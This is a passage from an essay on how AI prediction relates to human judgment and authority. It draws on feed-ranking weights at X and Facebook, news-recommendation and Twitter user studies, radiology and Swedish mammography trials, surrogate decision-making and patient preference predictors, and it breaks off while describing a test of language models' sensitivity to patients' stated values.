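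Caputo (2026) applies similar reasoning to government agencies in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. He argues that AI could greatly improve routine decisions, such as whether an applicant's medical condition meets the legal definition of a disability. But he thinks that balancing drug safety against patients' access to new drugs requires a democratic legitimacy "that technical systems, no matter how capable, cannot supply". He warns that letting an AI settle such questions risks "values laundering", in which a controversial choice looks like a neutral calculation. He notes that scholars have made the same complaint about scientific advisers, so having a human expert make the choice doesn't by itself solve the problem.

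Two other works put more weight on giving reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary if nobody can explain them, and that without an identifiable author or a way to appeal, the result is "governance by no one". *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that law draws its authority from a community's public debate, in which an AI can't take part. Language models already produce arguments that people find worth answering, so this second claim holds only if it means that an AI isn't a member of the community and doesn't have to live under its laws. Better arguments from machines wouldn't refute that claim, because it is about standing.

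### Delegation by consent and by rule

The simplest reply to the authority argument is that people can choose to hand over decisions. Estlund accepts this in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), where he says that some bosses can be legitimate. A patient who asks a machine to choose between two treatments has given it permission, and if the choice affects nobody else, the authority argument gives no reason to object. The argument therefore doesn't apply to many everyday decisions.

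But the town's residents can't consent on behalf of the farmers. Consent also has to be free, and machines that learn people's preferences may also influence them. The book *Algorithms and Autonomy* argues that legitimacy comes from processes that depend on people's autonomy, and that algorithmic systems can interfere with those processes. If a company used its model to persuade residents to give it more power, their consent wouldn't justify that power.

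A stronger reply is that elected bodies already bind everyone by delegating decisions to agencies and rules. A regional council could adopt the machine's estimate as its policy, for example by ordering the operator to release water whenever the expected damage to homes is more than three times the expected damage to crops. The farmers could then complain to the councillors and vote against them, even if none of the councillors could have worked out the figure of three.

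According to an essay in American Affairs, this resemblance to ordinary rules can mislead. We are used to deferring to rules, so we readily defer to machines too, but we may be unable to scrutinize their authority if nobody can explain their decisions. This concern applies strongly to a model that revises its own trade-offs, because the council might approve a ratio of three and find a year later that the operator was using five. Caputo proposes a legal test for when updating an AI system amounts to changing the rule it applies, and the agency would then have to repeat the public process. With a safeguard like this, delegating to a machine seems defensible. The authority argument therefore supports having people approve and review the rule, but doesn't require them to judge every case.

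Even that can become a formality that leaves the council, like the bank's risk committee, without real authority. But a council that approves every figure the machine suggests may still have authority, because the machine may have learned to suggest what the council wants, and the possibility of rejection may keep its developers careful. A better test is whether the councillors can say how a different figure would affect the farmers, and whether they could get the machine to use it. Keeping the ratio separate from the forecasts makes this easier, since the councillors can ask for forecasts of the damage under ratios of two, three and four. If the developers had embedded the ratio in training, the councillors might be approving a trade-off they couldn't see.

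### Is authority a complement to prediction?

Authority can be an economic complement to prediction, meaning that better predictions make the right to act on them more valuable. Suppose the dam operator needs the council's approval to release more water than the river can carry. The table gives illustrative yearly benefits in millions of dollars.

| Quality of the forecast | Benefit without approval | Benefit with approval | Worth of approval |
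|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two days ahead | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Three weeks ahead | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With two days' notice from a forecast, the operator knows when flooding the fields would save the town, so approval to flood them is worth much more than it was without a forecast. With three weeks' notice, the operator can empty the reservoir slowly without flooding anyone, so approval is worth nothing. Authority and prediction are therefore complements at first and then substitutes, as judgment and prediction were in the fraud example. They stay complements where even perfect prediction leaves a conflict, as when two patients need the same donated kidney.

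These figures include only the damage avoided. People may also value having a say for its own sake, and better forecasts don't necessarily change how much that matters to them.

Even where authority is a complement, it differs from the judgment Agrawal and colleagues had in mind. The council's approval counts because people elected its members, however well or badly they estimate the value of crops. One vote, like a bank's cost ratio, can cover years of decisions with little work. The councillors also can't charge what their approval is worth, because that would be taking a bribe. Authority could therefore become much more valuable to society without raising anyone's pay.

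Preparing and defending such decisions can take far more work than voting on them. According to Caputo, a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles changed one number, but took three years and involved 700,000 public comments. If better predictions expose more conflicts of this kind, they could create work for people who hold hearings, answer objections and handle appeals. But Caputo expects AI to explain proposed rules to the public and help agencies process the comments, so machines may do much of the extra work.

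## Recommender systems as a test

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and articles that people see online, have modelled preferences for longer than other AI systems and for far more people. They have taken over most of the choosing of individual items. People at the platforms still decide what counts as a good choice, although they rely heavily on experiments.

### How a feed scores a post

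The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes documentation for its main feed. As X (2026) explains, the system builds the feed in five steps:

1. It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches the rest of the network for posts similar to those the user has engaged with.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked.
3. A neural network predicts, from the user's history, how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions. These include liking, replying, clicking, watching a video, lingering on the post and tapping "not interested".
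4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Actions such as blocking the author have negative weights.
5. It marks down repeated posts by the same author and shows the posts with the highest scores.

The fourth step is the formula

score = Σ weight × P(action).

*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's analysis of the December 2026 release of the code, lists weights of 0.708 for a like, 20 for a share and −55.72 for "not interested". In August the weight for "not interested" was −43.2. The table shows how that change could affect two imaginary posts if the other weights stayed the same.

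| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Chance of "not interested" | Score in August | Score in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.128 | 0.115 |
| A provocative political post | 3% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.162 | 0.087 |

The predictions are the same in both months, but the photo moves ahead of the political post.

Here the probabilities are the prediction and the weights are the judgment. X keeps the two separate, as Gans recommends, so it can change a weight without retraining the network. X reports that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", so engineers no longer tell the system what makes a post relevant, but they still have to set the weights, such as counting a share as much as 28 likes.

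A platform can add survey answers to the score in the same way, by training a model to predict them and giving that prediction its own weight. But Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that platforms rarely have such answers, so engagement still dominates.

### Facebook's five points for an emoji

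In late 2017, Facebook users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how the company responded with a points system meant to reward "meaningful social interactions". According to a report carried by the television station KEYT, Facebook also surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. The answers helped it decide, for example, how much more a comment from a close friend should count than one from an acquaintance.

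The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* revealed from internal documents that Facebook counted every emoji reaction, whether "love", "haha" or "angry", as much as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook saw a reaction as a sign of a stronger emotional impression than a like.

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that one BuzzFeed list about white people drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience.

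One publisher's experience is weak evidence, but Facebook's own research was consistent with it. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the company found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, and that giving those reactions less weight limited the posts' spread. It eventually cut the weight to zero. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of the newspaper's findings, adds that this had no effect on engagement.

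### Editors against an algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) compared human editors with an algorithm on the homepage of one of Germany's largest news sites. From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly assigned each visit to one of two versions of the page. In one version, the editors ordered all the articles. In the other, they chose the top three and the algorithm filled fourth place. It picked one of the 80 or so articles on the page, from the category the reader seemed most likely to click on.

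Claussen and colleagues compared different visits by the same reader and found that the algorithm's choice drew about 4% more clicks. A simple average over all visits instead shows 1.1% fewer clicks for the algorithm, probably because it knew little or nothing about many of the readers, about a fifth of whom came only once.

| Situation | Who drew more clicks |
|---|---|
| Up to three earlier visits by the reader | Editors |
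| About five earlier visits | Algorithm, by a small margin |
| 50 earlier visits | Algorithm, by 18.5% |
| Days with surprising news | Editors |
| Six days without fresh data on readers | Editors, by 11% |

The algorithm needed data from only about five visits by a reader to outperform the editors, and its lead stopped growing after about 50. For readers with mainstream tastes, it matched the editors with no personal data. But the data had to be recent. In the first week of January 2018, a coding error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data about readers, and its choices soon did worse than the editors'.

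The editors did better on surprising days, such as when German athletes won Olympic gold medals or the parties made unexpected progress towards a coalition. This fits the argument that machines struggle with rare events. However, the editors may have won because they predicted better what would interest people that day, not because they had a better sense of what readers should know. The experiment measured only clicks, so an editor who gave fourth place to an important but dull story would have done badly.

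Claussen and colleagues reply that the editors also want clicks, because advertising pays for the site, and that the stories editors put on the homepage tend to be popular. But they found that the algorithm narrowed the range of topics each reader clicked on. Judged by clicks alone, this is a success if readers clicked more, regardless of how it affected their understanding of the news.

The algorithm also had the advantage of choosing a different article for each reader. The editors had to choose one for everybody, and no newsroom could tailor a page to each of 20 million monthly visitors. People still wrote all the articles and decided which 80 would be on the page. In the published version of the study, *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best mix of editors and algorithm would raise clicks by up to 13%.

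Cost also affected whether editors kept the work. The 2021 version estimates that automating the whole page would have earned the site about $18,270 more a month, while a data scientist to run the system cost about $7,200. Only about half of Germany's 50 largest news sites had the roughly 47.5 million monthly clicks needed to break even. Editors at smaller sites were therefore safe from replacement for a time, even if the algorithm was better, but cheaper software would change that.

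### What Twitter users said they wanted

Clicks don't show whether people were glad to have seen something, so Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users. For each of 806 users, in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then read these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

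Tweets in the engagement-based feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally vary) and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24. Users still rated them very slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed.

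There is therefore a gap between what people choose and what they value, as sceptics predict, but here it is modest and concentrated in politics. Still, matching a chronological feed is an easy standard to meet, because that feed only sorts posts by time.

Milli and colleagues then built a hypothetical feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and hostile than Twitter's. However, it mainly left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore satisfy people while giving them a more one-sided view of politics.

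Using hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets largely avoided this problem. But this adds an aim that users hadn't asked for, so somebody has to decide that it is worth pursuing. The simulation also had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. With a larger pool, people might have welcomed more civil tweets from the other side.

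A later study helps explain where the gap comes from. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They compared the answers with the values expressed in the users' feeds in autumn 2024. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts.

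People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies didn't, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. Among Democrats, replies had a slightly negative correlation with stated values. X's formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so it may have counted arguments as evidence that people wanted more of the same. If so, the neural network could be predicting replies perfectly, and the mistake would be in the weight that people at the company chose.

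Epstein and colleagues haven't tested that explanation by changing the weight, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. A repeat of the study also found a slightly positive match for Republicans. Still, X may have reached a similar conclusion about replies. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to its code, such posts earn no points for the replies they get. Whether the rule is active can't be confirmed, because one of the necessary settings isn't public.

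### When more engagement means less satisfaction

A platform could make this kind of mistake even if it cared only about its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a model that formalizes the inversion problem. Each user in the model has a reflective side, which enjoys posts for a while and then has had enough, and an impulsive side, which may keep scrolling anyway.

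After each post, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive side moves on to the next post without thinking with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness". Each post is worth v on average until the reflective side has had enough, and nothing after that. The time each post takes would be worth W elsewhere. The average number of posts per visit is then

1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p),

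and the average net benefit to the user is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

In each formula, the first part covers the posts the user wants to see, and the second covers the posts they scroll through past the point where they would rather have stopped. If the net benefit is negative, the user stays away. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
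| Original | 80% | 0% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 86% | 0% | 7 | 3.5 |
| Harder to stop scrolling | 80% | 67% | 7 | 0.5 |
| Harder still | 80% | 75% | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop scrolling, visits get longer until p reaches about 71%, at 7.5 posts per visit. At that point the user gains nothing from visiting, and any further increase in p makes them quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest visits always leaves the user with no net benefit.

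But moreish posts may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 as p rises from 0 to 100%. The user is then best off when p is about 55%, with 6.2 posts per visit. Up to that point, engagement and satisfaction rise together. A platform that maximises the length of visits would raise p to about 87%, where visits last almost 12 posts and the whole benefit has disappeared.

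The model assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will go. Someone who always expects to stop sooner than they do would keep coming back, so the platform wouldn't even get the warning of a sudden departure. But real platforms can observe more than the length of visits, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little additional data could help platforms tell the cases apart.

### Feeds that take instructions

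Language models make it easier for people to say what they want instead of leaving a platform to infer it. In February 2026, Meta's social network Threads began letting users post requests that start with "Dear Algo". *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026) reports that by June users could make these requests privately, asking for more baseball or less stressful news for one, three or seven days. In October, Facebook introduced a way for users to say what they would rather see, according to *Don't like your Facebook feed?* (Bell, 2026).

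The companies still decide what users may ask for. Instagram extended such controls to its main feed in June, but users can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). *Social media's next evolution* (Ammon News, 2026) describes the controls as also a way for companies to increase engagement. A request can therefore change which topics appear without changing what the company is trying to maximise.

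*The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool, built by Kolluri and colleagues, in which language models rate posts on 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, and users re-rank their feeds by the values they choose. In *PILOT* (2025), users write their own rules for what to exclude, include and put first. The system applies the rules to as many as 2,000 posts and explains why each post appears. Users of such a tool set their own weights, so they have something close to real authority over the feed.

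Most people probably won't write detailed rules, so the system in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) has a language model interview users until they have answered its questions clearly, then turn their answers into a description of the feed they want. Its instructions forbid the model to extrapolate beyond what the user has said. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test for language models that re-rank feeds, includes requests to see more or less of a topic. But it also tests whether models can recommend posts that serve a motive the user hasn't stated, which brings back the problem of inferring values from behaviour.

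Written instructions would fix the kind of error Epstein and colleagues suspect, in which the system counts an angry reply as approval. But the one-sidedness in Milli and colleagues' simulated feed came from doing what users asked, so written instructions wouldn't fix it.

### Who sets the objective

Machines have clearly replaced people in choosing items one by one. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that Twitter's users wrote about 400 million posts a day. No staff could have sorted them for each reader. Those who expected machines to learn judgment were right about this part of the work, at least where engagement is a fair guide to what people want.

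A few people at each company still set the objective. Their judgment came to matter far more as prediction improved, because one weight now affects every feed on the platform. This supports the 2016 claim that judgment gains value, but the work needs only a few people, as with the bank's cost ratio.

Platforms can tune the weights by trying different versions on random groups of users and keeping the one that does best, which might seem to leave even these people with little to judge. Facebook tested several versions of its points system before launching it, according to a spokesperson quoted by the Brazilian outlet Canal Meio. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, noted that Twitter stored its weights separately from its code because it changed them so often.

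The changes suggest that people still help set the weights. In Mick's figures, X strengthened the weight on "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, by 10%, 10%, 1.5% and 5%. The two rises of exactly 10% look more like someone trying round numbers than an automatic search, though experiments may well have decided whether X kept them. Companies also change some weights in response to events. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook had weighted live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts, but capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

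More importantly, an experiment needs a measure of success. Twitter's engagement-based feed beat the chronological one on time spent but lost on what users said about political tweets. Facebook's engagement stayed the same when the company stopped counting angry reactions, so an experiment that measured only engagement would have shown no benefit. The company had a reason to make the change only if it also cared about misinformation.

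So platforms can rely largely on experiments to set individual weights, but they have to choose the measure of success separately. They could partly automate that choice too, for example by using whichever short-term measure best predicts that people will still be users a year later. Someone would still have to decide that the aim is to keep users, rather than to inform them or leave them glad of the time they spent. That decision takes very little work. Kasy objects to treating it as a matter of good judgment alone because the people who make it answer mainly to the company's owners.

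## Clinical decisions as a test

Recommender systems treat clicks as evidence of what people want, which makes prediction hard to separate from judgment. The two are easier to separate in medicine. Later tests can often confirm whether a scan shows cancer. The decision to remove the cancer from a frail patient depends on what that patient cares about, which a scan can't show. If Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are right, AI should take over much of diagnosis and leave people with more decisions about treatment.

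### What radiologists do with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. (This is a different group from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb.) The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, estimated the probability of each condition and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. They saw only the X-ray for some patients, and for others they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

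Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' and the AI's answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one X-ray with a condition and one without, it rated the condition as more likely in the correct X-ray 85% of the time.

Even so, seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they weren't ignoring it. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

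Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as an independent second opinion even though they and the AI had looked at the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist and the AI each put one patient's chance at 30% because of the same faint shadow. The AI's figure adds nothing new, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treated the AI as independent and gave it full weight would rise to 62%. With the lower weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the experiment, the radiologist would still rise to about 40%.

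The radiologists' follow-up decisions imply that a typical radiologist considers a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm, which gives a 33% probability threshold for follow-up. The AI's redundant opinion would therefore lead to follow-up for a patient who doesn't need it.

The clinical history cut the radiologists' average error by only 4%, or about one percentage point. People therefore contributed information that helped them predict, rather than better judgment about payoffs. The AI lacked this information mainly because privacy rules make it expensive to prepare patients' notes for training. It was also an academic model from 2019 that could read only images, so a newer system that also reads the notes may remove the radiologists' advantage.

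### Dividing cases between people and AI

If radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own so badly, a hospital might do better to use them separately. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The best division depends on how much a missed case costs compared with the radiologist's time, which costs about $10.

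For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed one costs less than $100. If a missed case costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Dividing the cases to minimize costly errors would also save $4.90 per case in radiologists' time. How much prediction is left for people therefore depends on someone's judgment about the cost of a missed case. Agarwal and colleagues don't know that cost, so they give results for a wide range of values.

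The case for keeping people and AI apart depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. Without those mistakes, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Even then, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone when a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, because the radiologist would only agree with it.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest along with the AI's predictions, though showing them the predictions added almost nothing.

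The pattern extends beyond yes-or-no questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is a single trial of an old model, but a better model might not help doctors more if they still didn't know when to defer to it.

A hospital that divides cases this way also has to consider how its radiologists will maintain their skills. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided results worsened after they began using AI routinely.

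### The Swedish mammography trial

AI did improve results in a much larger trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram there. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious areas in the riskier images, but radiologists first read each image without the marks.

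The table combines these results with the recall and workload figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
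| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence that AI can improve prediction in ordinary practice and reduce the human work it requires.

The benefit to the women is less clear. The AI group had only about 11 fewer cancers that appeared between screenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found might otherwise have shown up at the next screening, when they could have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early probably helped many of the women.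 But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of women treated unnecessarily.

Someone has to weigh an earlier diagnosis against the risk of unnecessary treatment, and better detection means more women face this choice. In this respect the trial supports the 2016 argument.

The trial differs from the chest X-ray experiment in too many ways to show why AI helped in one and not the other. It used different software for a different disease, and biopsies confirmed the cancers. The AI also determined how many radiologists read each image. That may have mattered more than the advice it gave them, but the trial can't separate the two effects because it compared the screening procedures as a whole.

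### Who chose the thresholds

Every diagnosis that leads to action needs a threshold, so even a question that looks purely factual involves judgment. In the chest X-ray experiment, each radiologist decided when to recommend follow-up. The economists then estimated a cost ratio from those decisions and used it to divide the cases. This is a simple model of the radiologists' revealed preferences rather than the patients' preferences.

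In the Swedish trial, radiologists made the final decision to recall a woman, and two of them met to discuss difficult cases. However, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists were instructed to recall the 1% of women with the highest AI scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This group contained about 530 women, and there were 1,110 recalls in all. The trial's designers chose the cut-off of 9.8 to select this 1%, based on the distribution of scores rather than an explicit comparison of missed cancers and false alarms.

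The recall figures still give some information about the trade-off. Without AI, about 26% of the women recalled had cancer. If radiologists recall every woman whose risk is above some threshold, that threshold must be below 26%, the average risk among those recalled. This would mean that they treat a missed cancer as at least about three times as bad as a false alarm. The true ratio may be much higher, because the threshold could be far below the average.

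The software in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* flags a scan when its score reaches 40, a threshold that gives healthy women the same chance of a false alarm as the average radiologist does. It therefore copies radiologists' existing trade-off, whether or not that trade-off is right. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which radiologists met to discuss any scan that scored above a preset threshold, even if both original readers had cleared it. The radiologists still decided whom to recall, but the software could add cases for them to discuss.

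Sánchez also describes a system for diabetic eye disease that gives a result without a specialist checking it. In a trial of 900 people, it caught 87.2% of cases and wrongly flagged 9.3% of healthy people, compared with 1.5% in the Swedish trial. A more cautious threshold may make sense if a false alarm means only a visit to an eye doctor, but in that system the threshold is set before the patient arrives.

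Doctors who keep the right to disagree with an AI may use that right less over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of these findings, while others accepted nearly all. Patients' death rates did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. If they were checking less carefully, they would have kept formal authority while real authority moved to whoever set the AI's threshold.

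None of these thresholds came from the patients. That may be acceptable for a recall, which most people would probably want at similar levels of risk, but it is much harder to defend when the choice is between a longer life and a more comfortable one.

### How well relatives know what patients want

Medical decisions for patients who can't speak for themselves directly test whether other people can judge for them. Most people leave no written instructions, so a relative or another surrogate usually has to decide. Under the standard doctors call substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen.

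Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what they want, so they ask people who can still answer whether they would accept treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, and ask their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. In that review, surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. A later review of research on dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

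Whether 68% is good depends on how often a simple guess would be right. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* put four choices about stroke treatment to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer 76.5% of the time. The table uses the study's figures to compare their accuracy with that of a rule that predicts the most common answer for every patient.

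| Choice after a stroke | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or a trial that adapts as results come in | 49% | 58% |

The rule of choosing the most common answer does best every time, although it uses no information about the individual. It benefits from hindsight, since someone must first find out what that answer is, but a survey could do that.

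The averages don't show how often predictions were right for patients with unusual wishes, who most need someone to know them. Nineteen of the 200 patients wanted the procedure to remove the clot. Their surrogates predicted this for only two of them, and the rule would have predicted it for none. Surrogates were therefore slightly better than the rule at recognising unusual wishes, but they also wrongly predicted that nine other patients wanted the procedure.

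The evidence is mixed on whether talking about the subject beforehand helps. In one of the dementia studies, predictions were much more accurate when such discussions had taken place, but *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which they made little difference except that surrogates less often said they didn't know. Even people in close relationships seem to know less about each other's payoffs than the 2018 argument for human judgment might suggest.

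Hospitals don't reliably follow patients' wishes either. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records agreed with their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. This is an example of the inversion problem, because a machine that learned to reproduce those orders perfectly would match the stated wishes of fewer than a third of the patients.

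The error could also be unfair, as do-not-resuscitate orders show. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have these orders, and attributes this to cultural differences and a history of mistrust. A model trained on the orders could not distinguish a patient who wants resuscitation from one who avoids the form because they fear that doctors will neglect them. It might correctly predict that neither patient would sign, even though the second might choose differently after a frank conversation.

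### A model of the individual patient

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014, before AI was in wide use. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and treatment choices. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Rid and Wendler expected its estimates for an average person to be at least as accurate as those of surrogates. The stroke figures make that plausible, since even guessing the most common answer was more accurate than relying on surrogates.

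The main objection is that such a model can predict a patient's choice correctly without using the patient's own reasons. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values instead of statistics about people of the same race, age or social class. Suppose most people of a retired teacher's age and religion refuse a ventilator, so the model predicts that she would too. The prediction is correct, but she would refuse because she saw her brother spend his last months on one.

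Her reason for refusing also matters in practice, as it did for the two managers who rejected the same supplier. If a new treatment meant that patients usually left the ventilator within a week, she might agree to go on one, but the model would still predict that she would refuse.

Supporters of the idea responded with a personalised version, known as the P4. They would train a language model on material from the patient's life, possibly including social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* calls the result a "digital psychological twin". The P4 would answer the objection if it picked up the teacher's reasons from what she wrote about her brother, but much less well if it found only that people who write the way she does tend to refuse ventilators. Its predictions could be equally accurate in either case, so a test of accuracy alone would not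 show which it had done.

The P4's supporters still describe what it would do "if realized", so there is no record of its accuracy to compare with the simpler statistical model's. It will beat that model only if people's writing shows how they differ from others like them. That seems likely for someone who has written about a relative's death, but less so for someone who mostly posts holiday photos. Researchers could test both models on patients who can still say what they want, as they already do with surrogates, and focus on patients with unusual wishes.

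Such a test would not settle what to do when wishes change with illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. If all those changes reversed a patient's choice, a perfect model of what patients wanted when healthy would be wrong for about 30% of them once they were ill. Surrogates face the same limit. A more accurate model can't remove it, because someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later wish should count when the patient can no longer explain the change.

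Surrogates also disagree about whether the patient's wishes should determine treatment. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for others. Twenty-one supported using predictors, while the other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A common view was that the surrogate, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine the treatment. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

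This is the authority argument, made by people who have had to decide for a patient. It is weaker here than in the dam case, because the surrogate's right to decide exists largely to protect the patient. If a model predicted the patient's wishes more accurately than the surrogate did, the surrogate would need a good reason to ignore it. The fear about expensive care is a stronger objection, because a hospital that saves money when patients refuse treatment should not control the model that predicts whether they would refuse.

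### Telling a language model what the patient wants

Most patients can say what they want, but a language model still has to turn a general statement into a treatment recommendation. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) sets out a way to test this with four models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model receives a description of a patient and a statement of the patient's preferences, for example that quality of life matters more than length of life. Other statements express a patient's attitude to risk, cost, the burden of treatment, natural remedies or making their own decisions. For comparison, one version gives no preferences.

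The model then recommends a treatment and rates its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. It also reports whether it acknowledged the patient's values and whether they influenced its recommendation. Collecting both the rating and the self-reports is useful because a model could repeat the patient's words and still recommend the same treatment as before. A change in the rating is better evidence that the values mattered than the model's own report.

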